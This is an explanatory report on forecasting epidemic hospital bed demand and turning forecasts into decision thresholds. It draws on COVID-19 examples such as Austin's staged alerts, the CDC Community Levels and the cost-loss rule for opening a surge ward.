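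Supplies such as masks and drugs need a different calculation from beds. *Development of a resource modelling tool to support decision makers*, which describes a flu planning tool called AsiaFluCap, separates resources that patients occupy from those that they use up. Beds become free again, so planners need to know the number of patients on the worst day. For supplies that are used up, they need to know total use and the date when stocks run out. In New York, anaesthetics and dialysis drugs ran short even though the state as a whole never ran out of beds.

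### When the beds run out

If the region has room for 375 epidemic patients and 626 need a bed, 251 people go without one. Most forecasts calculate this shortage but leave out how it can change the epidemic.

High bed occupancy may lead to more deaths among patients who do get a bed. Kimura, Hosozawa and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19-specific Prefectural Hospital Bed Utilization Rate and In-hospital Mortality*, followed 58,175 hospital patients in Japan from May 2020 to November 2022. They compared patients by how full the COVID-19 beds in their prefecture were at diagnosis.

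| COVID-19 beds in use | Patients who died | Odds of death after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.4% | 1 |
| 25% to under 50% | 3.5% | 1.35 |
| 50% to under 75% | 5.9% | 1.89 |
| 75% or more | 6.9% | 2.16 |

Worse care may not explain all of this pattern. When beds are scarce, doctors admit only the sickest people, who are more likely to die anywhere. Kimura and colleagues adjusted for age, weight and existing illnesses. When they also adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival, the link weakened but remained, though that measure was missing for 77% of patients. The link was also absent in the first two waves and in the last. The study supports the idea that crowding increases deaths, but a planner shouldn't put 2.16 into a model as the effect of a full ward.

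Bed shortages can also cause infections. *SIRI+Q model with a limited capacity of isolation* (2025) examines diseases that officials control by isolating infectious people in a limited number of places. Once the places are full, officials can no longer isolate everyone who is infectious, and the disease spreads more freely. If the 251 people without a bed are infectious, they may infect the relatives who care for them, and some of those relatives will need beds a week or two later. This effect matters most for diseases such as Ebola, where treatment centres also isolate patients.

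A full hospital distorts the data too. If all 375 of its places are taken, its occupancy stays at 375 however many more people need care, and a model fitted to that number will show demand levelling off. IHME (2020), a health research institute at the University of Washington, warned of a similar problem when it lowered its forecasts of US bed demand on 5 April 2020. It said the lower numbers might partly reflect overstretched hospitals in places such as New York turning away moderately ill patients. A tool that combines forecasts with treatment capacity should therefore also collect counts of people waiting for a bed or sent home without one.

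### What early COVID-19 bed forecasts got wrong

On 22 March 2020, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, warned that the state could need 110,000 hospital beds but had 53,000. At the peak in early April, fewer than 19,000 people were in hospital with COVID-19.

One cause was the assumed ratio of hospital admissions to deaths. IHME's first models used CDC data suggesting more than 11 admissions for every death. A version in early April used about seven, and by the middle of the year the ratio was about four. For 1,000 deaths, that change lowers the estimate from more than 11,000 admissions to about 4,000. Doctors at first admitted almost anyone they thought had the virus, but later admitted only people who needed oxygen or more intensive treatment, so the ratio depended on hospital practice as much as on the disease.

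Places with few cases had to borrow such ratios from elsewhere. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* describes how officials in Hawaii consulted IHME's model while deciding whether to convert hotels or a convention centre into hospitals. For states with fewer than five deaths, the model used an average from the seven US locations with the most cases. *Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide* describes a similar problem at a university hospital, which based its first model on other places' epidemics and expert opinion. That model predicted 116 ward patients and 47 in intensive care, but the actual numbers were 66 and 34. Forecasts improved once the hospital could use its own patients' records.

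The supply estimate was also wrong. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, based on IHME's model, compared demand with licensed beds and average annual occupancy. It estimated that the United States would be 9,079 beds short at the peak (95% interval 253 to 61,937). But hospitals had cancelled operations and states had waived the rules on adding beds, so licensed beds and average occupancy did not reflect how many beds were available in April 2020.

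Stay-at-home orders slowed the virus, so some of the gap in New York wasn't an error. Before mid-March, Hupert had given state officials an estimated range of 13,800 to 61,000 patients at the peak, and the true figure fell inside it. Mateen and colleagues also judge British models that included lockdown "remarkably accurate" for the country as a whole, though the most influential one didn't show which hospitals would fill up.

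### Joining the epidemic to the hospital

AsiaFluCap had already linked an epidemic model to 28 hospital resources in 2012, before those early forecasts appeared. During COVID-19, the *EpiBeds* model gave the UK's health service weekly forecasts of admissions and occupied beds. It followed patients along different routes, such as from a ward to intensive care and then to recovery or death. Its developers fitted it to actual occupancy and hospital deaths.

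The PANDEM-2 project modelled hospital supply in more detail. *A Hospital Resources Model for Pandemic Planning & Preparedness*, by Green, Beishuizen and colleagues, describes a model for Germany and the Netherlands with three connected parts. The first simulates infections, the second moves patients through wards and intensive care, and the third tracks beds, nurses, doctors, ventilators, protective equipment, oxygen and mortuary space. The simulated ward stops admitting patients as soon as it runs out of beds, nursing time or protective equipment. Users can test emergency measures, such as giving each nurse more patients, and compare up to six runs side by side.

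Eleven people, two of them hospital managers, gave feedback after a workshop in February 2023. Their median score for usefulness was nine out of ten. That score is encouraging about the design but doesn't show whether the numbers are right, and Green and colleagues call for validation studies. The model also uses estimated national data, so it could miss the kind of local shortage that England had.

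Testing the parts separately is more informative, because a good epidemic model can hide a bad resource calculation. Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan (2024) did this for US models in *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models*. They first compared eight models' hospital forecasts with the winter wave of 2020–21. Two models often predicted no peak, and the others typically got the peak's size wrong by around 50%. The comparison used only each model's median forecast, so it didn't test whether the stated ranges were reliable.

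They then tested how the resource calculators would perform with a perfect epidemic forecast by giving them real hospital data. The ventilator calculators assumed that a fixed share of intensive care patients, such as 54%, would need a ventilator, but the actual average varied between about 40% and 75%. For gowns, a World Health Organization tool estimated a US peak of 7 million a week, while one from Johns Hopkins University estimated 3 billion. Dividing 3 billion by the number of hospitals gives about 70,000 gowns a day for each, which would have quickly exposed the problem. The Johns Hopkins tool was designed to take deaths from a whole wave as input, rather than a single week, which may explain part of the gap.

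Joined models can also change plans made years ahead. Many rich countries have aimed to stockpile enough antiviral drugs for a quarter of their population. Gavish and Huppert (2026), in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, asked whether that stockpile would keep hospitals working. In their worst US scenario, a quarter of the population falls ill and 12% of them, or roughly 9.6 million patients, need hospital care. If they arrived evenly over six weeks and each stayed four days, they would fill more than 900,000 beds. In a realistic wave, they would need about 2 million beds at the peak, but the system breaks down at around 150,000 extra patients.

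Treating everyone who falls ill would still leave a peak of 800,000 to 1.4 million. In a moderate pandemic, however, the drugs could cut the peak from about 210,000 to 150,000 or fewer. Gavish and Huppert deliberately chose optimistic assumptions. Severely ill patients stay longer than four days, and intensive care would fill before general wards, so real shortages would probably be worse.

For decisions over the next week or two, a hospital may need a much simpler forecast. Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units*, built one from predicted arrivals, lengths of stay and transfers, using data hospitals already held. Several Dutch hospitals used it in the second wave. *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy* (2026) describes a system at Freiburg's university hospital that needs only the location, admission time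 and discharge time of each stay, and sends the results to different dashboards for different staff. Because it relies on records of past stays, it can't predict demand from a new disease, but a system like this could forecast how many beds other patients will occupy.

Simple methods work only while the relationship between cases and bed occupancy stays stable. North West London's health leaders received twice-weekly bed forecasts based on recent cases, age and vaccination. Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy*, found an average error of 10.8% of actual occupancy from July to mid-October 2021. The error rose to 20.0% by mid-December and to 110.4% when Omicron arrived. The 95% intervals contained the true figure 98% of the time at first, but only 8% during Omicron.

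The model was based on how many beds a given number of Delta cases filled, and that number was different for Omicron. *Near-term forecasting of Covid-19 cases and hospitalisations in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Watson and Maclaren, 2024) uses one model to predict cases and another to predict the share of those cases who will need hospital treatment, so that share can change over time. The forecasts were reasonably good for one to three weeks ahead when tested on data from October 2022 to July 2023 that hadn't been used to fit the models. That is long enough to postpone operations or book temporary nurses, but no variant as different as Omicron was from Delta arrived during the test period.

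## Turning a forecast into a risk measure and a threshold

A hospital that knows how many beds it may need and how many it can staff must still decide whether the gap justifies acting. Suppose a hospital group has 500 staffed beds for epidemic patients and could open a surge ward, an extra ward for the duration of the wave. Its forecast for two weeks from today has a median of 450 occupied beds and a 90% interval of 300 to 675.

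The interval extends far beyond 500, and there is about a one in three chance that the beds will run out, but a manager who looks only at the median sees 50 spare beds and does nothing.

### Four ways to state the risk

| Measure | In the example | Most useful for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | 33% chance of needing more than 500 beds on day 14 | Deciding whether to act | The size of the shortage |
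| Expected shortfall | 31 beds | Comparing hospitals or plans | Whether shortages are small and likely or large and rare |
| Time until capacity is passed | 17% chance within ten days, 33% within 14 | Deciding when to act | How bad the shortage gets |
| Coloured level | Amber, if amber means 20% to 50% | Alerting many people at once | Differences within a colour |

The forecast is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve. The uncertainty is therefore a matter of multiplying and dividing: 675 is the median times 1.5, and 300 is the median divided by 1.5. The exceedance probability takes two steps:

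$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(675/450)}{1.645} \approx 0.247 \qquad P(X > 500) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(500/450)}{\sigma}\right) \approx 0.33$$

Here X is the number of beds needed and σ is the spread of the bell curve. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and 1.645 is the value with 5% of that curve above it.

The expected shortfall is the average number of beds the hospitals are short across all the futures drawn from the forecast, counting zero when there are enough. Out of 1,000 futures, about 665 have enough beds and the other 335 are short by an average of 94, so the expected shortfall is about 31 beds. In finance, "expected shortfall" usually means the average over the bad outcomes alone. A second hospital group could have the same 33% chance of running out but be only ten beds short when it did. Its expected shortfall would be about three beds, and it might manage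 by discharging a few patients early.

How soon demand passes capacity depends on how demand grows. Suppose 360 beds are occupied today and demand grows at a steady but unknown rate. It passes the capacity of 500 beds in about three weeks on the median path, in about a week on the path that leads to 675, and never on the path that leads to 300. A single date would hide this range, so it is better to give the chance of running out by each date, which here is 4% within a week, 17% within ten days and 33% within two weeks. If the surge ward takes ten days to open, there is a 17% chance that the beds will run out before it is ready, even if the manager decides today to open it.

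Real demand is less steady. It can rise above 500 on day 11 and fall back by day 14, so the chance of running out at some point in the fortnight may be higher than the chance of running out on the last day. Measuring that difference requires a forecast made of whole trajectories.

### When should the ward open?

Let C be the cost of opening the ward and L the loss that it would prevent if the beds ran out. Opening costs C whatever happens. Not opening costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Opening is therefore cheaper when:

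$$pL > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Under the cost-loss rule, if opening the ward costs $200,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm if it were needed, the threshold for opening it is a 20% chance that it will be needed. At a 33% chance, doing nothing costs about $330,000 on average, so the ward should open, even though it probably won't be needed.

In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) derive an equivalent rule by comparing how bad the two possible errors are. If missing a surge is w times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act when the probability of a surge is above 1/(1 + w). In the surge-ward example, a false alarm wastes $200,000 and a missed surge costs a net $800,000 ($1 million minus the $200,000 saved), so w is 4 and the threshold is again 20%. In the paper's three examples, an official who considers both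 errors equally bad should act above 50%, one who thinks false alarms are twice as bad ("don't cry wolf") above 67%, and one who thinks missed surges are twice as bad ("better safe than sorry") above 33%. These officials could reasonably disagree about the ward even if they read the same forecast.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The probabilities are reliable, so that shortages follow about a third of the forecasts that give a 33% chance. If the forecasters were overconfident and the interval should have been 225 to 900, the chance of running out would be 40%. Because the median is below capacity, more uncertainty strengthens the case for opening the ward.
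- The loss is the same whether the hospitals are one bed short or 200.
- The ward prevents that loss but doesn't change how many people fall ill. This is reasonable for beds, but closing schools changes the forecast itself and calls for a causal scenario.
- The manager has to choose now. In fact they could wait four days for a better forecast and still open the ward on day 14, but the chance of running out before it opens would rise from 17% to 33%.
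- The manager cares about average cost. A hospital that could not recover from one disastrous week might reasonably act at a lower probability.

The second assumption is the easiest to relax. Suppose instead that each extra bed costs one fifth of the loss from one patient going without. The 501st bed has a 33% chance of being needed, so it is worth adding. Each further bed is less likely to be needed, and the chance falls to 20% at about 554 beds, so the ward should have about 54. If a bed costs C and a patient going without one is a loss of L, the general rule is to provide for the 1 − C/L quantile of demand, which here is the 80th percentile. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to fields such as supply chain management.

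Sometimes officials cannot get more beds or ventilators and can only divide what they have. Gerding and colleagues show that the division that minimizes expected unmet need gives every place the same probability of running out. In one of their examples, two places have forecasts of the same shape, with average needs of one unit and four. With five units to share, they should get one and four, and each then has a 37% chance of needing more. With ten units, they should get two and eight, and the chance falls to 14%. This method counts a patient without a ventilator as equally bad everywhere, which officials may not accept if one place has no other hospital nearby.

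### Two missing corrections

So far the example has assumed that reports are complete and every nurse is at work. If the forecast used reports that capture only 90% of admissions, the true median is 450 ÷ 0.9, or 500 beds, and the whole interval rises in proportion. Staff sickness could also reduce the 500 staffed beds to 450.

| Correction | Median demand | Staffed beds | Chance of running out | Expected shortfall |
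|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 500 | 33% | 31 beds |
| Missing reports | 500 | 500 | 50% | 58 beds |
| Staff sickness | 450 | 450 | 50% | 52 beds |
| Both | 500 | 450 | 67% | 87 beds |

Two faults of 10% double the probability. They don't change the decision at the 20% threshold, because the uncorrected forecast of 33% was already above it. With a 40% threshold, the ward would stay closed under the uncorrected forecast but open under any of the corrected ones.

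The corrections also change how large the ward should be. With both corrections, the 80th percentile of demand is about 615 beds and the hospitals can staff 450, so they need 165 more instead of 54. With a tenth of the staff off sick, they probably couldn't find nurses for that many beds, so the manager should ask neighbouring hospitals to take patients.

If the forecast came from the hospitals' own counts of occupied beds, dividing by 0.9 would count the patients with unreported admissions twice, because the bed counts already include them.

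### Austin's staged alerts

A probability that changes every day is a poor basis for rules that a whole city must follow, so most public systems use a few levels instead. (EpiGuard, an AI system described later, also reports risk levels.) Austin, Texas, had one of the best-documented systems. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) explains how a group of modellers, officials and hospital leaders built it in spring 2020.

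They wanted to keep intensive care from running out of beds and to spend as little time as possible under strict rules. The trigger was the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions, because case counts rose and fell with testing and deaths came weeks too late. With 331 intensive care beds for COVID-19 patients, simulations from October 2020 gave these levels:

| Stage | New admissions a day | Example rules | Estimated cut in transmission |
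|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Under 10 | Avoid large gatherings | 51% |
| Yellow | 10 to 20 | Masks, partial limits on indoor dining | 60% |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | No indoor dining | 69% |
| Red | Over 120 | Stay at home | 78% |

The triggers use observed admissions, but Yang and colleagues used a forecast to set them. They simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times and searched for the triggers that kept intensive care within capacity in at least 95% of runs at the lowest total cost. They then tested these triggers on 300 new runs and compared them with other rules.

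| Rule for the strictest stage | Chance that intensive care runs out | Median days in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Austin: 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Only two stages: 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| Protect total hospital beds: 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 |
| Based on France: COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 38% | 39 |
| Based on Harvard's criteria: 25 new cases per 100,000 people a day | 0% | 42 |

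The rule designed to protect total hospital beds failed because intensive care would fill before Austin's roughly 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients did. The French rule, triggered by intensive care occupancy, led to more lockdown than Austin's and a far higher chance of running out of capacity. Intensive care occupancy rises after admissions do, so a city using that trigger starts lockdown late and then needs a longer one to bring the numbers down. France's real system also required high incidence before it reached the top level, which could only have delayed the response further.

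Austin's rule was likely to do better in this comparison because Yang and colleagues chose its triggers using the same model and goals as in the comparison. The results are better evidence of the danger of late indicators than of how the French system performed in France.

Levels can also change too often. Suppose the surge ward opens whenever the risk is above 20%, and the forecasts on four successive days give 19%, 22%, 18% and 21%. The hospitals would open the ward, close it and open it again within three days. One solution is to use two thresholds, such as opening the ward above 20% but closing it only below 10%. Austin's model used the same trigger in both directions but required at least two weeks in each stage. That is easier to explain, though a city may have to stay locked down for several days after admissions have fallen.

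In October 2020, hospitals reduced their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier two-stage version of the work, lists a related limitation, that it ignored the beds winter flu would fill. The modellers recalculated with the lower capacity and found that the orange and red stages should start earlier. The city feared that announcing this immediately would damage public trust, so it waited until admissions began to rise.

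Austin entered the red stage on 23 December. The number of intensive care patients peaked at just below 200 on 12 January. If officials had kept the old capacity figure, the red stage would have started later and the hospitals would probably have run out of beds.

By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The Austin area also spent the fewest days of any in the state under the restrictions that Texas imposed when hospitals filled up. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the system, and Austin differs from other Texan cities in ways besides its alerts. Officials also had a local model of admissions and mobility that forecast hospital demand three weeks ahead, so the results can't be credited to the triggers alone.

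### The CDC's COVID-19 Community Levels

In February 2022, CDC introduced three levels for every US county. They replaced an emphasis on transmission levels, which *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies* had based on cases and the share of positive tests. By 2022 many infections were mild, and CDC wanted a measure of severe illness and pressure on hospitals. CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) gives the thresholds:

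| New cases per 100,000 in a week | Indicator | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | New admissions per 100,000 in a week | Under 10 | 10 to 19.9 | 20 or more |
| Under 200 | Staffed beds with COVID-19 patients | Under 10% | 10% to 14.9% | 15% or more |
| 200 or more | New admissions per 100,000 in a week | Never | Under 10 | 10 or more |
| 200 or more | Staffed beds with COVID-19 patients | Never | Under 10% | 10% or more |

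The worse of the two hospital indicators set the level. At the high level, CDC recommended that everyone wear a mask indoors in public.

Taking the worse indicator avoids a fault of risk scores that add indicators together, which is that low scores can hide a high one. *A multi-method approach to modeling COVID-19 disease dynamics in the United States*, for example, scores a county 1, 3 or 9 on each of several criteria, then weights and combines the scores. Suppose three criteria have equal weight, and a county with full hospitals scores 9 for hospital capacity but 1 for new cases and 1 for vaccination. Its average is 3.7, close to the score for medium risk.

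Under the worst-indicator rule, every added indicator makes a false alarm more likely. If three independent indicators each give a false alarm in 10% of weeks, at least one will do so in 27% of weeks. Italy took an intermediate approach for its 21 regions and autonomous provinces. *COVID-19 response*, an account of Italy's weekly assessments, describes how officials separately rated the probability of uncontrolled spread and its impact on hospitals, then combined the two ratings and adjusted the result for the health system's resilience. They also required the data to meet a minimum standard of completeness before they made an assessment.

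A county's CDC level could rise without any change in its hospitals. A county with 190 cases per 100,000, 12 admissions per 100,000 and 8% of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients was at medium. If a testing drive raised reported cases to 205 per 100,000, the county moved to high, and everyone there was supposed to wear a mask.

The levels also contained a hidden value judgement. CDC chose the thresholds by how well they ranked counties. Its score was the chance that, of two counties at different levels, the one at the higher level would have the worse outcome three weeks later. Six combinations of thresholds scored between 0.79 and 0.81 on average, so the data gave little reason to prefer one to another. The score also did not reflect whether a missed surge is worse than a false alarm, although the right threshold depends on that judgement.

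As a result, nobody could tell how much risk "high" meant. Bilinski and colleagues note that the thresholds did not correspond to any specific future death rate. Yaesoubi, You and colleagues (2023) object in *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* that CDC never tied the thresholds to whether local hospitals would run out of room. They instead proposed simple decision rules that predict whether hospitals will pass a stated limit within four or eight weeks. They trained the rules on simulated epidemics because past data could not show how a new variant would behave.

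In May 2023, when the federal emergency ended and CDC lost its national case counts, it replaced the Community Levels with levels based only on hospital admissions. It kept the admission thresholds of 10 and 20 per 100,000 but dropped the two other indicators that the Community Levels had used. *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) found that the old and new levels had agreed more than 99% of the time across 3,220 counties, so the two dropped indicators had rarely changed a county's level. But most of the disagreements came in February and March 2022, when incidence was high and people most needed a warning, and the old level was higher in every disagreement.

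CDC now rates respiratory illness on five levels, from "very low" to "very high". *Illness Levels Over Time* bases them on the share of emergency department visits that are for acute respiratory illness, which includes everything from colds to COVID-19. The levels show how common respiratory illness is, but they don't measure beds or staff.

CDC's seasonal outlook also leaves out capacity, and its range is too broad for a decision about a surge ward. The *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that CDC expected a combined hospital peak within 20% of the previous winter's, and that the actual peak fell in that range. For a hospital group with 500 beds that peaked at 450 patients the previous winter, the range runs from 140 spare beds to a shortage of 40.

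### When the disease changes and the threshold doesn't

The number of deaths associated with a given number of hospital admissions can change substantially within a year. Scobie and colleagues estimated the ratio of COVID-19 deaths to hospital admissions at 0.17 up to March 2022 and 0.07 in the following year. At CDC's threshold of 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, these ratios imply that deaths fell from 3.4 to 1.4 per 100,000. Vaccination, earlier infections, better treatment and new variants probably all contributed. A county that kept the same threshold was therefore taking the same precautions when it could expect less than half as many deaths.

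Bilinski and colleagues measured what this does to accuracy. They tried to predict, three weeks ahead, which US states would have more than one COVID-19 death per 100,000 people in a week. A threshold of five weekly admissions per 100,000 was right more than 90% of the time in three quarters of the study period, which ran from spring 2021 to autumn 2022. In the second and third quarters of 2022, it was right less than half the time.

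One solution is to re-estimate the threshold every week. A simple statistical model uses the most recent weeks with known outcomes to turn current admissions into a probability of high mortality, and officials act if that probability is above their chosen cutoff. In 2022, these adaptive rules were right 77% to 83% of the time for states, compared with 45% to 68% for the best fixed rules based on cases, admissions and beds. Adding case counts and bed occupancy to admissions brought little improvement, so a health department with little data could still use the method.

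In simulations, the adaptive rules did worse than fixed ones when waves were extremely sharp. They also adjust based on deaths, which come late, so Bilinski and colleagues compare them to a fire alarm that sounds once a surge has begun. An official who waited for the model to adjust to an unusually lethal variant would act too late.

People may also suspect officials who keep changing a threshold, as CDC did with its wastewater levels, of changing the rules to suit themselves. Officials could avoid this by committing to the part of the threshold that reflects values and updating the rest. For example, a health department could announce that it will act at a 20% chance of running out of beds, and publish each week the number of admissions that currently corresponds to that risk. The number would rise if the disease became milder and fall if nurses left.

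From June 2021, the WHO's regional office for Africa classified 47 countries every week to decide where to send support. A country was on "alert" if cases or deaths had risen by at least 20% over two consecutive weeks, or if cases were at least 30% above the previous peak. Meeting both conditions meant "resurgence". *Assessing the utility of the COVID-19 epidemic Situations of Concern classification system* (Ogundiran, Abbate and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with 146 national waves.

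For 67% of waves, an alert came within three weeks before or after the start, but only 26% had an alert by the week they began. Alerts were late partly because countries such as Chad and Lesotho were slow to report.

After Omicron, the share of wave peaks with the stricter "resurgence" label within two weeks fell from 55% to 17%, probably because few later waves could exceed the enormous Omicron peak by 30%. WHO began revising the criteria in September 2022, months after the problem appeared, and added test positivity and hospital admissions. Alerts improved and identified the start of 80% of waves, but the "resurgence" label did not improve.

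A separate label, "very high incidence", applied to any country with at least 500 weekly cases per 100,000 people. Seychelles, which has fewer than 100,000 inhabitants and tested thoroughly, had this label for most of the period. Ogundiran and colleagues consider the country's response highly effective and say that the label caused political tension and economic harm. The criteria did not measure treatment capacity, so a country that was finding its cases could get the same label as one whose hospitals were failing.

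### Can anyone price a full hospital?

Many people will object that the cost-loss rule needs numbers nobody has. A ward has a budget, but nobody has agreed on a price for a patient who dies in a corridor or for a surgeon's cancelled operations. Gerding and colleagues make a similar but milder objection to Bilinski's weights, which they say aren't clearly derived from the costs of any particular policy.

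The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a shortage and the burden of opening the ward. A manager who opens the ward only above 50% is acting as if a shortage were just twice as bad as opening it. Someone who acts at 5% is treating a shortage as 20 times as bad. Setting a threshold without stating the ratio still involves this judgement but leaves it unexamined, as happened with CDC's levels.

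The arithmetic in this reply is right, but the implied ratio reflects what a manager values only if the rule's assumptions hold. A manager who waits for 50% may care a great deal about patients but distrust the forecast or doubt that the ward would find nurses. Stating the ratio still helps to show which of these the disagreement is about. If the manager says that a shortage would be ten times as bad as opening the ward, the discussion should turn to the forecast or the nurses.

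A rough estimate of how the loss compares with the cost is often enough. At a 33% chance of running out, the ward is worth opening if the loss it prevents is at least three times its cost. Committee members who put the loss at four times the cost, ten times the cost and "beyond price" would therefore all open the ward. They need a more exact figure only if someone's estimate is close to three. The committee can also be asked how many false alarms it would accept. A 20% threshold means accepting up to four unneeded wards for each one that is needed.

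Austin's planners set a 5% limit on the chance that intensive care would run out, then looked for the least restrictive rules that stayed within it. This avoided putting a price on deaths, but the planners still had to compare the restrictions with each other. They assumed that a day in each stage of restrictions was ten times as bad as a day in the stage below, so one day of staying at home was as bad as ten days without indoor dining. A restaurant owner or a parent of school-age children might dispute that ratio, but it is stated explicitly. The 5% limit is also a value judgement, though a mayor can defend it in public more easily than a price per life.

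The people who pay for a precaution are often not the people it protects. The hospital pays for the surge ward, but patients bear most of the loss if it stays closed, so a manager who counts only the hospital's money will set the threshold too high. Shearer and colleagues warn that pandemic policies can worsen existing inequalities, and want planners to find out what the affected communities value as carefully as they estimate the epidemic. They want models to set out the options rather than choose one. For the surge ward, that means deciding before winter who sets the 20% threshold, and consulting some of the people who might need the beds.

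## Presenting the result and staffing the link to decision makers

Suppose the hospital group has agreed to open its surge ward when the chance of running out of beds passes 20%, and this week's forecast gives 33%. Somebody still has to present that number to the manager in a usable form. The manager may then have to explain it to a board that has never met the modellers.

### What users wanted and what they got

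During COVID-19, many decision makers received forecasts as scientific papers. In the international survey by Christen and colleagues, 48% of the 123 people who answered had received forecasts as graphs, 40% as interactive dashboards and 39% as papers. In every income group, more people wanted graphs and policy briefs than had received them, while papers were received more often than wanted. One interviewee thought papers shouldn't be the main tool but were sometimes useful as proof of the work behind the advice.

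Dashboards were common but not as widely preferred. Using one takes time, digital skills and practice, which were obstacles in places such as Malawi. Some regional and local officials valued dashboards, but people rarely used them in senior policy meetings. An official in Iceland said leaders there wanted to know whether things would be twice as bad, half as bad or much the same.

Seeing uncertainty stated explicitly gave confidence to 72% of respondents in high-income countries and 83% in upper-middle-income countries, but only 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income countries. The last figure is only three of 13 people, but the gap between the richer and poorer halves of the sample is too large to be due to chance.

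Briefings for poorer countries should still include the range. Respondents were asked what makes a forecast credible, which is different from what helps someone choose well. Those in poorer countries had also received uncertainty ranges far less often, which may be why they didn't name them. In interviews, they put more weight on who had made the forecast and whether an expert was there to explain it. One respondent at an international organisation found labels such as "high certainty" more intuitive than statistics, and a briefing can include both.

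One template won't suit every user. In the same survey, 81% of respondents in high-income countries named the reproduction number as a valued measure. Respondents in low-income countries rarely named it, and their most common choice, at 76%, was the projected effect of an intervention. Officials in Madagascar used daily forecasts to position ambulances, while those in Malawi used forecasts to decide where to put treatment centres. An ambulance service needs tomorrow's figures for each district, and a ministry planning a treatment centre needs forecasts for the next few months. The measure, area and time span have to change with the user, but every briefing can answer the user's questions in the same order.

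### A one-page briefing

Here is a specimen for the hospital group, dated Friday 4 December.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should we open a 54-bed surge ward? It takes ten days to open. If we decide today, it will be ready on the 14th. Tuesday is the last day to decide if we want it by the 18th, but waiting until then raises the chance of running out before it opens from 17% to 33%. |
| Risk | There is a one in three chance (33%) that we will need more than our 500 staffed beds on 18 December. We agreed to open the ward above 20%. |
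| Options | **No ward:** 33% chance of running out, average shortage 31 beds. **Ward ($200,000):** 20%, 17 beds. **Ward, and postpone operations to free 46 more beds:** 12%, 10 beds. |
| Data confidence | Medium. Bed counts are complete, but one hospital hasn't reported staff sickness since Tuesday. If a tenth of our staff are off, the risk without the ward is 50%. |
| What would change this advice | Keep the ward closed if neighbouring hospitals agree to take more than 54 patients, or if the middle forecast for the 18th falls from 450 patients to below 406. |
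| Next update | Tuesday 8 December, 9 am. Call the duty analyst with questions before then. |

The first row gives the decision and its deadline, so a manager who reads no further knows what to do and by when. The risk appears with the threshold the group chose earlier, which shows that the advice follows from the group's own rule rather than the modeller's preference.

The table compares all three options on the same measures, including the average shortage (the expected shortfall). It shows that opening the ward alone leaves a one in five chance of running out, which a recommendation without the comparison would have hidden. The row on what would change the advice helps the manager decide which phone call to make this afternoon, and it makes a reversal on Tuesday look less like a mistake.

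The page leaves out the reproduction number and the model's name and list of assumptions, which belong in a longer document for anyone who wants to check the work. Australian research from before the pandemic found that policymakers needed long reports to feel secure in the advice, but had no time to read them.

### How policymakers read graphs

A briefing like this usually comes with a graph. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (*Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, 2025) asked 27 people in 13 countries and territories which graphs had worked during COVID-19. Most of the people who were asked what helped mentioned simplicity without prompting. An adviser in South Korea thought modellers overused heatmaps and dashboards, and said the most important graph was a plain epidemic curve that continued into its forecast.

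Some additions to that curve helped. Many teams drew a horizontal line at the number of intensive care beds, and Australian modellers added a table with the probability of crossing their line. Teams in Canada and the UK greyed out recent days with incomplete reports. Keeping the same colours and layout every week let officials learn to read the graph and ask for changes to it. In Uganda and the UK, policymakers understood doubling time more easily than Rt, because they didn't have to remember that an Rt of 1 separates growth from decline.

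Modellers disagreed about whether to draw a line through the middle of the forecast. Many groups stopped drawing it because officials focused too much on its exact values. New Zealand's modellers instead drew 10 to 15 simulated paths, and Australia's did something similar. After a few weeks, Australian officials could see for themselves when a forecast was unusually uncertain. But South Korean officials who saw several estimates during the Delta wave couldn't tell whether numbers were going up or down, so the modellers showed a single best estimate when Omicron came. Decision makers in Hong Kong and mainland China also found wide intervals confusing and asked for estimates they could act on.

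This disagreement matters less for a decision with a threshold. The surge ward's manager needs to know how many paths end above 500 beds. If five of the 15 paths on the graph do, the manager can see the one in three chance without knowing what a median is.

Graphs can also persuade too well. One interviewee worried that people who see colourful moving maps find it very hard not to believe them.

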